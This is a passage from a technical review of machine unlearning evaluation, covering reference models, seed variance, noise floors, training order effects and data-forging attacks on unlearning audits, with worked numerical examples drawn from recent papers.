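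Hubble also tests unlearning on unusually well-memorised text. Membership inference attacks on the largest perturbed model almost perfectly identified biographies that appeared 256 times, with AUCs between 0.98 and 1. For biographies that appeared once, the AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. When the original and the reference start out this similar, an unlearning method that does nothing scores well.

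### What the cheaper substitutes leave out

TOFU and MUSE retrain only the fine-tuning stage. This gives a true reference for data that entered at that stage, but it can't remove anything the model learned earlier. If a company fine-tunes a model on medical records that were already in its pretraining data, repeating the fine-tuning without them still leaves a model that was pretrained on them.

Success on fine-tuning data may not carry over to pretraining data either, because how well a model retains text depends on when in training the text appears. Wei and colleagues trained six further models in which the inserted passages appeared during only part of the training. A model trained on the passages only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Fine-tuning data comes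 even later, so it poorly represents what a model has learned from documents scattered through pretraining.

One possible reference is a checkpoint saved before the target data entered training. Developers often save copies of a model during training, so this reference may require no extra training. But an early copy has also missed all the retain data that came later. Suppose a run covers 500 billion tokens and the forget set first appears after 400 billion. The checkpoint is then 100 billion tokens short, and it may do worse than the finished model on every subject. A low score on the forget set could come from the missing target data or from the missing fifth of the training. The finished model might also have learned part of the target material from the later retained text.

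Continuing training from the checkpoint on retained data alone would fix this and produce a proper reference, using a fifth of the compute of a full run. This works only if the target data entered training late and the developer knows when. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so documents on any common subject appear almost from the start.

**A smaller study** could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes one fortieth of the computation of one of Hubble's largest models. But scaling down introduces two opposite errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, so a small model understates what a large one would retain. They also found that the same number of repetitions has less effect in a larger collection of text, so a small collection overstates it.

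Some differences may appear only in larger models. Hubble's 1-billion-parameter models memorised popular and unpopular books about equally well, while its 8-billion-parameter models memorised popular books slightly better. The problem is worse for a capability that the small models lack. If neither the small original nor the small reference can plan a laboratory procedure, comparing them cannot show whether the forget set would have taught a large model to do it.

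**Held-out data in place of unseen data.** The reference never saw the forget set, so one might estimate its behaviour there from how an existing model treats other examples that it never saw. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, build an unlearning method for image classifiers, ReGUn, on this idea. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of forgotten pictures and count how many belong to each class.
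2. Draw held-out pictures with the same class counts.
3. Run the held-out pictures through a frozen copy of the original network and average its predictions into one distribution, q.
4. Train the network to give predictions closer to q on every forgotten picture in the batch, while also training it on retained pictures as usual.

The frozen network is the original, so it still carries the influence of the forget set. Mirlach and colleagues expected this influence to matter little when averaged over pictures the network had never seen. They checked by substituting a retrained network, and the results supported their expectation when the forgotten pictures were selected at random.

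The averaging also has a drawback. Suppose a batch contains 50 cats and 50 dogs, and the original network recognises both almost perfectly. Then q gives cat and dog a probability of about one half each, and this is the target for every picture in the batch, though a retrained network would usually be confident that a given cat is a cat. Training on the retained pictures counteracts this effect. In the experiments, ReGUn was competitive with standard methods, and membership inference attacks gave results close to those for retrained networks. So the procedure can work reasonably well, but q is not an estimate of what the reference would predict for any particular picture.

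Held-out data is a good stand-in when the forget set is a random sample. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that in this case the reference model's accuracy on F is probably close to its accuracy on new data:

Pr[ | accuracy on F − accuracy on new data | ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|t²)

This is because a random forget set is simply more new data to a model that trained on neither set. With 1,000 forgotten examples, a gap of 5 percentage points or more has a probability of at most about 1.3 per cent. With 100 examples, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing about a gap of that size.

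The argument fails when people choose the forget set for its content, as they do when they want to remove a subject or a capability. If F contains every picture of one celebrity in the training data, the original network may still recognise held-out pictures of that person, because it learned the face from F. A target based on held-out pictures would therefore be much too high, since a network retrained without F would not recognise the face, as in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments.

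Researchers have also tried to predict or imitate the reference model instead of training it. Georgiev and colleagues estimate a retrained model's outputs from the effect that individual training examples have on predictions. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say this approach works well but doubt that it scales once all the computation it needs is counted. Distillation, which trains a new model to copy an existing model's outputs, can produce a model similar to the reference with less computation.

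### Tuning against the reference

Researchers who have a reference can misuse it by using it to choose the settings of the method they are testing. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show how this happens with gradient ascent and with a variant that alternates ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They applied both to small image classifiers with many combinations of settings and scored the results with KLoM. Most runs either hardly changed the network or wrecked it.

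In an apparent exception, some runs of plain gradient ascent brought the network close to the references without breaking it when the task was to forget just ten random pictures. But those runs needed the right learning rate and stopping point, which could be identified only with the KLoM score. Gradient ascent has no natural end point, since the loss on the forgotten pictures can keep rising long after it has passed the reference's. Even the best stopping point is a compromise because, as with SCRUB, different pictures need different amounts of unlearning.

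If researchers try 20 learning rates and examine the network after each of 50 steps, they have 1,000 candidates, and the best may look excellent even if nearly all the others are bad. If they publish the best score, it reflects both the method and a search that relied on the reference models. Someone unlearning data in practice has the same 1,000 candidates but no reference for picking the good one. If they had a reference, they could use it instead, since it is a working model that never trained on the forget set.

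Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the rule for choosing settings beforehand, or at least choose them without looking at the final measure. For a large random forget set, one rule is to stop when accuracy on that set has fallen to the level of accuracy on new data, although matching accuracy is a weak test. Another option is to tune on some forget sets that have references and apply the same settings to others. The settings may not transfer well, because Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found large differences in difficulty between forget sets. On a set of highly influential pictures, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On another set, some runs of the alternating method improved the score without breaking the network. To forget 0.2 per cent of the data, however, they needed about 25 per cent of the computation of a full retraining, so trying four settings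 would take as much computation as training a reference.

Sometimes no stopping point helps. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a simplified form of logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, and derive formulas for the weight each feature gets from original training, retraining and the ascent method. For example, a feature might always point to the correct label and appear in 100 of 1,000 retained examples but only 5 of 100 forgotten ones. Deleting the forgotten examples raises its share of the data from 9.5 to 10 per cent, so by these formulas retraining increases its weight slightly. The ascent method lowers the weight because it penalises the model for getting the five forgotten examples right. The weight therefore moves away from the reference from the first step, and is closest to it before ascent begins.

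Selection of this kind inflates a method's score, so a failure despite it is more convincing. Wei and colleagues searched over settings for each of the three methods they tried on Hubble, and even the best resulting model missed the target. If one had succeeded, it would still have needed a test on a forget set not used in the search.

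## How much do reference models vary between training runs?

Even an unlearning method that was tuned fairly can be judged unfairly, because the reference model it has to match is only one of many that training could have produced. Suppose two reference models, trained on the same retain set with different seeds, score 40 and 46 on questions about the forget set. An unlearned model that scores 46 matches the second exactly but misses the first by 6 points, so a 6-point gap is no evidence that the method failed. The noise floor is the distance between two reference models that differ only in training seed, and researchers can't reasonably expect an unlearned model to get closer to its reference than that.

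### Where the differences come from

In language models, a new seed can change the training sequences themselves, as well as the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers 50 pretraining runs, used software that shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of equal length, so each seed cuts and joins the documents in different places.

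Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same model either. Lanyon and colleagues fixed the seeds in their software but still allowed GPU operations whose results can vary slightly from run to run. These operations affect the gradients used in every weight update, so small differences can build up during training.

If reference models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of s, the gap between two independently trained references has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.4s. With s = 3 points, gaps of 4 points are ordinary even between models that are equivalent by definition. Comparing an unlearned model with the average of ten references reduces the standard deviation of the gap to about 1.05s. It can't reach zero, because the unlearned model is a single draw.

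### Room for a result

Judging a method by its distance from the reference also requires an upper point of comparison, the original model's distance. If the original is 40 points from the reference and the noise floor is 4, a method that ends up 6 points away has removed most of the difference. If the original is only 5 points away, a method that changes nothing would also appear to succeed, as with the biographies that appeared only once in the training data of Hubble's models.

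Standard image collections can have the same problem. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, starting from ten original networks with different seeds. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, the original networks classified about 100 per cent of the forget set correctly and the retrained ones 99 per cent. The untouched original did as well as six of the unlearning methods, and better than gradient ascent, on a combined measure of how far a network's accuracies are from the retrained network's. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the original networks scored 98 per cent and the retrained ones 55 per cent, a large enough gap to distinguish between methods.

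Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, turn this requirement into a check to run before any unlearning. They worked with models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They fine-tuned each original model on 1,000 questions and each reference on the 900 that it was supposed to keep. A benchmark passes only if

accuracy of the original on F − accuracy of the reference on F ≥ 0.15

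and the two models' accuracies on the retain set differ by at most 0.03. No forgotten question may have a duplicate in the retain set.

Five combinations of model and benchmark passed, with gaps between 0.18 and 0.21, and went into the main study. A sixth had a gap of 0.14, and Khan and colleagues excluded it rather than relax the rule. They also excluded MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented personal profiles, where the original model answered 18.9 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly and the reference model 6.2 per cent. Differences between unlearning methods within that 13-point range would be about as large as the error from testing on only 100 questions.

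Mistakes elsewhere in an experiment can also shrink the gap, so the audit checks the scoring and training code too. When the prompt left out the answer options, a scorer that accepted any answer containing the right letter cut the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 on one benchmark and to −0.01 on another, although the models had not changed. Two deliberate coding errors, one of which was training for one pass over the data instead of eight, removed nearly all memorisation of the forget set without causing an error message. A researcher who missed either kind of mistake could apply a useless unlearning method and report a near-perfect match with the reference.

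The gap also depends on how closely the test follows the training questions. When Khan and colleagues just rotated the answer options, the gap fell to between 0.05 and 0.11 for two of their three model families. Those models had mostly memorised particular questions with the options in a particular order. An unlearning result on the exact questions would therefore be weak evidence of whether the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

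A weakness of the check is that its threshold doesn't come from a noise floor. Khan and colleagues chose 0.15 because it is about three times the standard error of a difference between two accuracies on 100 questions. They trained only one reference for each combination, with seed 42, so they could not measure how much references vary between seeds. In one case the original scored 0.99 and the reference 0.81. If another seed had produced a reference that scored 0.85, the gap would have been 0.14 and the benchmark would have failed the check.

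The same limitation affects one of their main results. Of 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retain set, 132 were closer to the reference than the original was in accuracy, but 159 were further from it in internal activations. This could mean that the methods moved the models' scores toward the reference's without making their activations more similar. But the original and the reference shared a seed and a pretrained starting point, which may have kept their activations unusually close. Without a population of references, we can't tell whether the unlearned models were further from the reference than a second reference would have been.

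### Seeds for training and seeds for unlearning

Many unlearning methods also involve randomness, so researchers often run them several times with different unlearning seeds. But they usually start each run from the same original model, so they can't tell how the result depends on that model's training seed.

Lanyon and colleagues measured both effects. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with 75 training seeds, and applied each unlearning method to every trained network with ten unlearning seeds. This produced 750 unlearned networks for each method and forgetting task. Ten of the 15 tasks removed a whole class of pictures, and the other five removed one kind of picture from a broader class.

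With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each of them, the uncertainty of the average result is

variance = (1/I) × (training variance + unlearning variance / J)

Training variance measures how much a method's typical result changes from one original network to another. Unlearning variance measures how much results differ between runs that start from the same original network. Raising J reduces only the unlearning variance, because every extra run starts from the same original network and shares its peculiarities.

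UNSIR, a method that first impairs a network and then repairs it, shows how much this matters. For its accuracy on forgotten classes, the training variance was 38.6 and the unlearning variance 22.9, in squared percentage points. The formula then gives:

| Training seeds (I) | Unlearning seeds for each (J) | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
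| 1 | Unlimited | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 points |

Running UNSIR ten times on one original barely reduces the standard deviation compared with running it once, while running it once on each of ten originals cuts it by two thirds. Training the extra originals takes a lot of compute, so Lanyon and colleagues also work out the best compromise, which for UNSIR is about three unlearning runs per original. Even so, estimating forget accuracy to within one point with 95 per cent confidence would take about 184 originals. These figures are averages over tasks that differed a great deal, so they are a rough guide at best.

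The usual practice of repeating unlearning on one original network is most misleading for deterministic methods, which give the same result each time. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, is one such method. Its unlearning variance is zero, so the repeated runs make it look perfectly reliable. But in a corrected version of the code, its training variance on whole classes was 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points between originals.

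Training seeds were not always the main source of variance. A method that retrains on random labels reduced accuracy on forgotten classes to almost zero every time, so neither the training seed nor the unlearning seed mattered. When the method had to remove only part of a broader class, variance across unlearning seeds was about six times the variance across training seeds.

The retrained baseline usually varied less than the unlearned networks, so a researcher can't dismiss UNSIR's variation of 6 or 7 points as the normal randomness of training. If references score 50 per cent give or take 1 point, and unlearned models score 50 per cent give or take 6, the method has still failed, because the distributions differ even though the averages match.

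The baseline is probably stable partly because of the tasks. A network retrained without a whole class should score near zero on that class whatever the seed, as Golatkar and colleagues' networks did on a removed celebrity. Reference models may vary more when the forget set consists of scattered examples that they can partly infer from other data.

Lanyon and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a small test on language models, using five training seeds and TOFU's 1 per cent forget set. With gradient ascent, results for individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes, so a paper that used only one of those seeds could have reported almost any of them.

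### Ten seeds on faces and photographs

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon et al., 2026) tested several of the same methods with ten seeds on photographs of 105 celebrities, comparing the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained networks for each seed. When the task was to forget a random 0.1 per cent of the training photographs, a ResNet-18 unlearned with random labels was on average 48.9 points less accurate than the retrained network, with a standard deviation of 34.0 points. For SSD on a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, the average shortfall was 55.0 points, with a standard deviation of 38.0.

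An average gap can also be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the ResNet-18, simply continuing to train on the retain set gave an average gap of only 2.8 points, but the standard deviation was 24.3, so a typical run missed its reference by a wide margin.

These spreads are much larger than a noise floor would be. They include the effects of initial weights, data order and randomness in the unlearning method, as well as a new random forget set for every seed. The collection has 17,534 photographs, so a forget set of 0.1 per cent contains at most 18, and a single photograph changes the accuracy on it by at least 5.6 points. When the task was to forget everything about one person, the spreads were often far smaller. UNSIR on the ResNet-18 differed from the reference by 89.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.0, so it failed consistently.

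Cadet and colleagues found that a method's performance could vary across seeds even when the forget set was fixed. They also looked for regularities among the reference models by running a membership inference attack on CIFAR-100. The attack wrongly flagged the same 10 per cent of the forget set as training data in all ten ResNet-18 networks retrained without that set. Coin tosses would have flagged only about 0.1 per cent of the images in all ten.

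Any network trained on the rest of the data evidently responds to some pictures as if it had been trained on them. Lee and colleagues' privacy score uses a retrained model to correct for such false alarms, and the ten reference models show that some of them occur regardless of the seed.

### Capabilities that only some runs acquire

The average performance of language models is fairly stable across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy on standard tests, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models had loss spikes during training and their performance dropped suddenly. A developer who trained only one reference model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these two, and might then have judged a model damaged by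 unlearning to be a good match.

Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ between seeds was only about 0.5. On a four-option test where each model chooses every option equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions and different answers to the rest, even if their scores are identical. The noise floor is therefore low for total accuracy and high for individual answers, and researchers need to measure it on the same test they use to judge unlearning.

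Some capabilities vary more sharply, with each run either acquiring them or not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and gave each copy different random weights in its final attention layer and output layer. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. Copies in one group scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, with no such split.

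This experiment is only a partial stand-in for pretraining, since most of the weights started out the same and the groups differed mainly in their ability to follow a format. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in small models that they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The example questions fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order alone. On new sentences where the rules disagreed, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, although they had trained on the same mixture of data.

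In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether van der Wal and colleagues' models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training, and the ability appeared abruptly between one saved checkpoint and the next. Two reference models could therefore differ completely on such a task just because training stopped shortly before one of them would have learned it.

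Larger models acquired this skill more reliably, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters mastered the answer format in every run. Larger models still vary between seeds, though, most likely in the capabilities that a model of their size can only just learn. In the question-forming experiment, variation even grew with size. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, while six-layer models split between very high and very low scores.

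Suppose 30 per cent of reference models acquire some capability and score 100 on a test of it, while the rest score 0. A developer who trains one reference has a 70 per cent chance of getting a target of 0 and a 30 per cent chance of getting 100. Averaging many references gives a target of 30, but an unlearned model that scored 30 would not resemble any of them. It would be more informative to report the share of references that have the capability and compare it with the share among unlearned models made from several originals.

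Seed variation can also make the forget set look responsible for a capability it did not affect. If half of all training runs acquire the capability with or without F, the original will have it and the reference will lack it in one out of four comparisons. That 100-point gap would easily pass Khan and colleagues' check, and asking more questions would only make the result look more certain.

Ruling this out takes many references. If none of ten has the capability, the true share of runs that produce it could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten runs would all lack it about 5 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 references, all lacking the capability, which is practical for a ten-minute fine-tuning run but not for a large pretraining run.

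## Is there a single model that would have resulted?

Even 59 references would only show what one training recipe produces. A developer must also decide which recipe to follow, because "the same training without F" can mean several things. Suppose D contains 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them from F. With F included, "train on 550 billion tokens" and "go through the data once" describe the same run. Without F, the first requires another 50 billion tokens from somewhere, and the second produces a shorter run. Each instruction gives its own distribution of reference models, so training more seeds can't reveal which instruction is right.

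### What "without F" leaves open

Developers can leave the gap empty or fill it with repeated or new text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered dangerous biology text out of pretraining data, used both repeated and new text. Its models trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. A strong filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the first stage and 9.36 per cent in the second, and the filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens. A weaker filter removed 4.96 per cent of the documents in the second stage. *Deep Ignorance* replaced these with documents that a blocklist had flagged but a classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

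All three options have side effects. A shorter run may leave the reference model slightly worse at everything. Repeating documents makes it remember them better. Filling the gap with harmless science teaches it more about neighbouring subjects, which might help it infer some of the missing material.

Someone also has to decide how to remove a passage from the middle of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests three ways of training models without medical text: removing whole documents, keeping the medical tokens as context without training the model to predict them, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with placeholders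 did as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Part of the difference probably comes from medical sentences in documents that the document filter kept. It is also debatable whether a model that reads medical tokens only as context has trained without them, since they still affect how it learns to predict the surrounding words.

Before a final training run, developers usually try several values for settings such as the learning rate. If they chose those values using all of D, researchers could train the reference model with the same values or repeat the search on R. They usually keep the same values. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), for example, the retrained model reuses the original's recipe without any tuning, while some of the unlearning methods are tuned over 36 combinations of settings.

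*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) gives a small example in which this choice changes the answer. A model estimates one number from n data points, and its only setting decides whether it reports their average or always reports 0. With n = 10, nine points are −0.1 and the tenth is 10. The developer picks the setting by cross-validation, which predicts each point from the others and adds up the squared errors. The total is about 113 for the average and 100 for zero, so the model reports 0.

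Suppose the developer must now delete the tenth point. A reference trained on the other nine with the old setting also outputs 0, so the original model already matches it and there is nothing to unlearn. If the developer repeats the cross-validation, the average fits the nine remaining points perfectly and the reference outputs −0.1. Cross-validation had selected the old setting only because of the deleted point, so a reference that keeps this setting is still partly influenced by that point. Suriyakumar and Wilson built the example around an extreme outlier. Deleting one record from a huge collection would rarely change the best learning rate, but removing 8 per cent of all documents could.

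Developers now often use existing models to write training data for new ones, as *FictionalQA* (2025) describes. Suppose a model trained on F writes a million practice questions that become part of D. The questions aren't in F, so they stay in R under a literal reading of the definition, even though some may repeat facts from F. A developer could instead delete them, or replace them with questions from a model that never trained on F.

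A record can also influence a model through people's decisions. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, show that retraining may not protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. For example, a model might reveal that a patient has a hereditary disease, and her relatives might withdraw their own records in response. If she then withdraws hers, the whole family is missing from R, and their absence could reveal her diagnosis. A model retrained on R would be a perfect reference by definition, but the contents of R would still depend on what the earlier model had learned from her record.

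Three ways of filling the gap, two ways of choosing settings and three ways of handling later data give at least 18 recipes. The best one depends on the purpose. To predict what a company would have released without F, it makes sense to replace the missing text and tune again, since the company would probably have done both. To isolate the effect of F, researchers should change as little else as possible, though every option changes something else. If they have enough compute, they could train references under two or three recipes and use the distance between them as they use the noise floor between seeds.

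### The same data in a different order

The order of training also matters, because language models learn in stages. After pretraining, developers usually train them to follow instructions, then to behave safely or to reason better. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when two models go through the same stages in different orders and then the same unlearning procedure. They studied local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The simplest local method is gradient ascent.

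The difficulty arises in a model with a single weight, which each training stage moves halfway from its current value to a target. The target is 1 in stage A and 4 in stage B. This is a one-dimensional case of the training rule Yu and colleagues analyse, which penalises movement away from the previous stage's weights. Starting from 0, training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 2.25. Training on B and then A moves it to 2 and then to 1.5. If stage A's data is the forget set, the reference model trains only on B and ends at 2, regardless of the order in which the original model was trained.

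Gradient ascent pushes the weight away from A's target of 1. At a learning rate that increases the distance from this target by 10 per cent per step, the two models move as follows:

| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 3.44 | 1.97 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 147.7 | 59.7 | 88.0 |

Seven steps of ascent bring the model that trained on B first almost exactly to the reference. They take the other model further away, because it started above the reference and ascent moved it up. You can't tell from the forget set and the current weight alone which way the reference lies. By step 50 the gap has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and both models are useless.

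Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δ_t the difference after t steps. Then

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where η is the learning rate, X is the matrix of the forget set's k inputs, and I is the identity matrix. In the one-weight example, M is 0.1.

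To get this formula, they subtract one model's update from the other's. The forget set's correct answers appear in both updates and cancel out. They then split Δ₀ into two parts. The part in directions that the forget set's inputs don't cover stays the same throughout, while the part in directions they do cover grows at every step. If the data come from continuous distributions, the growing part is almost certainly not zero, and a random test set with at least k examples will detect it. So after some number of steps t₀,

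average squared difference in predictions ≥ c (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data, the learning rate and the initial difference. Two models that were each within ε of the same reference, by this squared measure, could be at most 4ε apart. Once the bound exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must have missed the reference.

### Does each order have its own reference?

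Whether a model trained on A and then B shares a reference with one trained on B and then A depends on how much of stage A the forget set F covers. When F is all of stage A, as in the one-weight example, removing it leaves only stage B, so both models have the same reference. When F is only part of stage A, the rest of A can still come before or after B. If order is part of the training procedure, each model should then match a reference trained in its own order, so there are two references.

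Gradient ascent eventually fails even when each unlearned model is compared with its own reference. The distance between the references is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one model must eventually move far from its own reference. But this isn't strong evidence that order matters, because gradient ascent on a squared error, if run long enough, moves almost any model away from any fixed target, even if there is only one possible training history.

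In practice, researchers stop much sooner. In the one-weight example, five steps increase the gap by a factor of only 1.6. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth would reduce the 50-step factor from 117 to about 1.05, but each model's distance from the forgotten target would also grow by only 5 per cent, so the models would have forgotten almost nothing. The general bound holds only after t₀ steps, so evidence about shorter unlearning runs has to come from experiments.

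### Four orders, five language models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's questions about invented authors, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and refusals to answer unsafe questions. The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or fourth in training. The other three datasets stayed in the same order, so removing the refusals leaves the same sequence in all four cases. The four versions of each model therefore have the same reference, and the objection about separate references doesn't apply.

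They then unlearned the refusals for one pass over that dataset, or roughly 35 updates, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO. The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of 21 phrases of refusal. With gradient ascent, the scores were:

| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
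| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The models forgot least when unlearning came right after they learned the refusals. This held for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely. Unlearning used half the learning rate for the two largest models, which may help explain their lower scores. Side effects also depended on order. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on math problems differed between orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 28 points for the largest Qwen model.

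In a smaller experiment, training order affected whether unlearning one response also suppressed another. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They tried all six orders and then unlearned one of the offers. In the two orders where the model had learned that offer first, both offers became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the unlearned wording became unlikely.

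Yu and colleagues didn't train the shared reference, so their results show that the unlearned models ended up far apart but not how far each was from the target. The versions also differed somewhat before unlearning, although some pairs of Llama models that started with nearly identical predictions still diverged. Most combinations had only one run because of the cost. Since gradient ascent can give very different results with different training seeds, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds for the smallest Qwen model, and the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few updates and then widened. The effect of learning the refusals last is more convincing than any single score because it recurred across models and methods.

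The paper's title is broader than its result. The theorem covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and the evidence on NPO and SimNPO is experimental. Neither covers the many practical methods that also train on retained data, or methods like Bourtoule and colleagues' sharding that prepare for deletion during the original training. Certified methods that rely on more access or stronger assumptions are also outside the paper's scope. Yu and colleagues describe a choice between three goals: using only the forget set's gradients, not needing the model's training history, and matching the reference. They show that no method can achieve all three for every model trained in stages. In the one-weight example, someone who knew the training order could stop the B-then-A model after seven steps and leave the other unchanged.

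### Different data, same weights

Different datasets can also produce the same weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call the deliberate use of this fact "forging" in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and estimates the mean of some numbers. Each training step takes a small batch and moves w towards the batch's average:

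new w = w − η (w − batch average)

The batches {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have an average of 2, so they produce exactly the same update. If a developer trains on both and someone later asks to have the 3 deleted, the developer can edit the training log so that every {1, 3} reads {2, 2}. The log then shows a model that never trained on the 3, even though the weights haven't changed, and anyone who recomputes the steps will find them correct.

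Neural networks also average over batches, and Thudi and colleagues show that large batches make forging easier. If the updates from individual examples have a total variance of σ², the average over a batch of b examples satisfies

Pr[batch update is at least ε from its mean] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for a batch of 100,000. So two large batches from the same source will usually produce nearly the same update, even if they share no examples. As the batch size grows, the probability that one dataset can be used to forge a whole training log from another approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance above zero.

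They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When a training step's batch contained the unwanted picture, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000, the remaining error was around 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

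Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot prove unlearning with either the final weights or a log of the weights during training. If unlearning only requires weights that training without F could have produced, the original model may already qualify, and the developer can claim to have unlearned F without changing the model. They argue that a definition of unlearning must therefore describe a procedure that removes the data's influence, and that a developer needs evidence of having followed it that an outside auditor can check.

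This is a serious problem for definitions based on one model's weights, but less so for definitions that compare distributions. In the example, honest training on the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 2, would bring w close to their average of 1.67. It would produce the forged log only if it used {2, 2} at every step. If each batch is a random pair from the three numbers, that happens one time in three, and the chance of it happening 50 times in a row is about 1 in 7 × 10²³. The forged result is possible without the 3 but extremely unlikely, so the distributions differ and doing nothing isn't exact unlearning.

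Thudi and colleagues answer that a developer who controls how batches are drawn can adjust the sampling until the distributions match too. Comparing distributions works only if the procedure includes a fixed sampling rule, and an auditor would have to check that the developer followed it.

### How exact can a forgery be?

The {1, 3} example is easy because each data point is a single number. In a real network, a forged batch has to reproduce the changes to thousands or billions of weights at once. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) give conditions for checking a given training step. If the conditions hold, no other data could have produced exactly the same update. They held at every step the researchers sampled. The researchers allow no error, reasoning that the same software, hardware and seeds should reproduce a calculation exactly.

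Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this too strict, because a verifier often won't have the original hardware. They propose counting a forgery as successful if its error is no larger than the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats the calculation. They measured those differences on four networks with about 1,600 to 5.7 million parameters. At ordinary numerical precision, the largest difference was about 10⁻⁶. When they forged entire batches at this precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large, so a verifier who knew what to expect would easily notice them.

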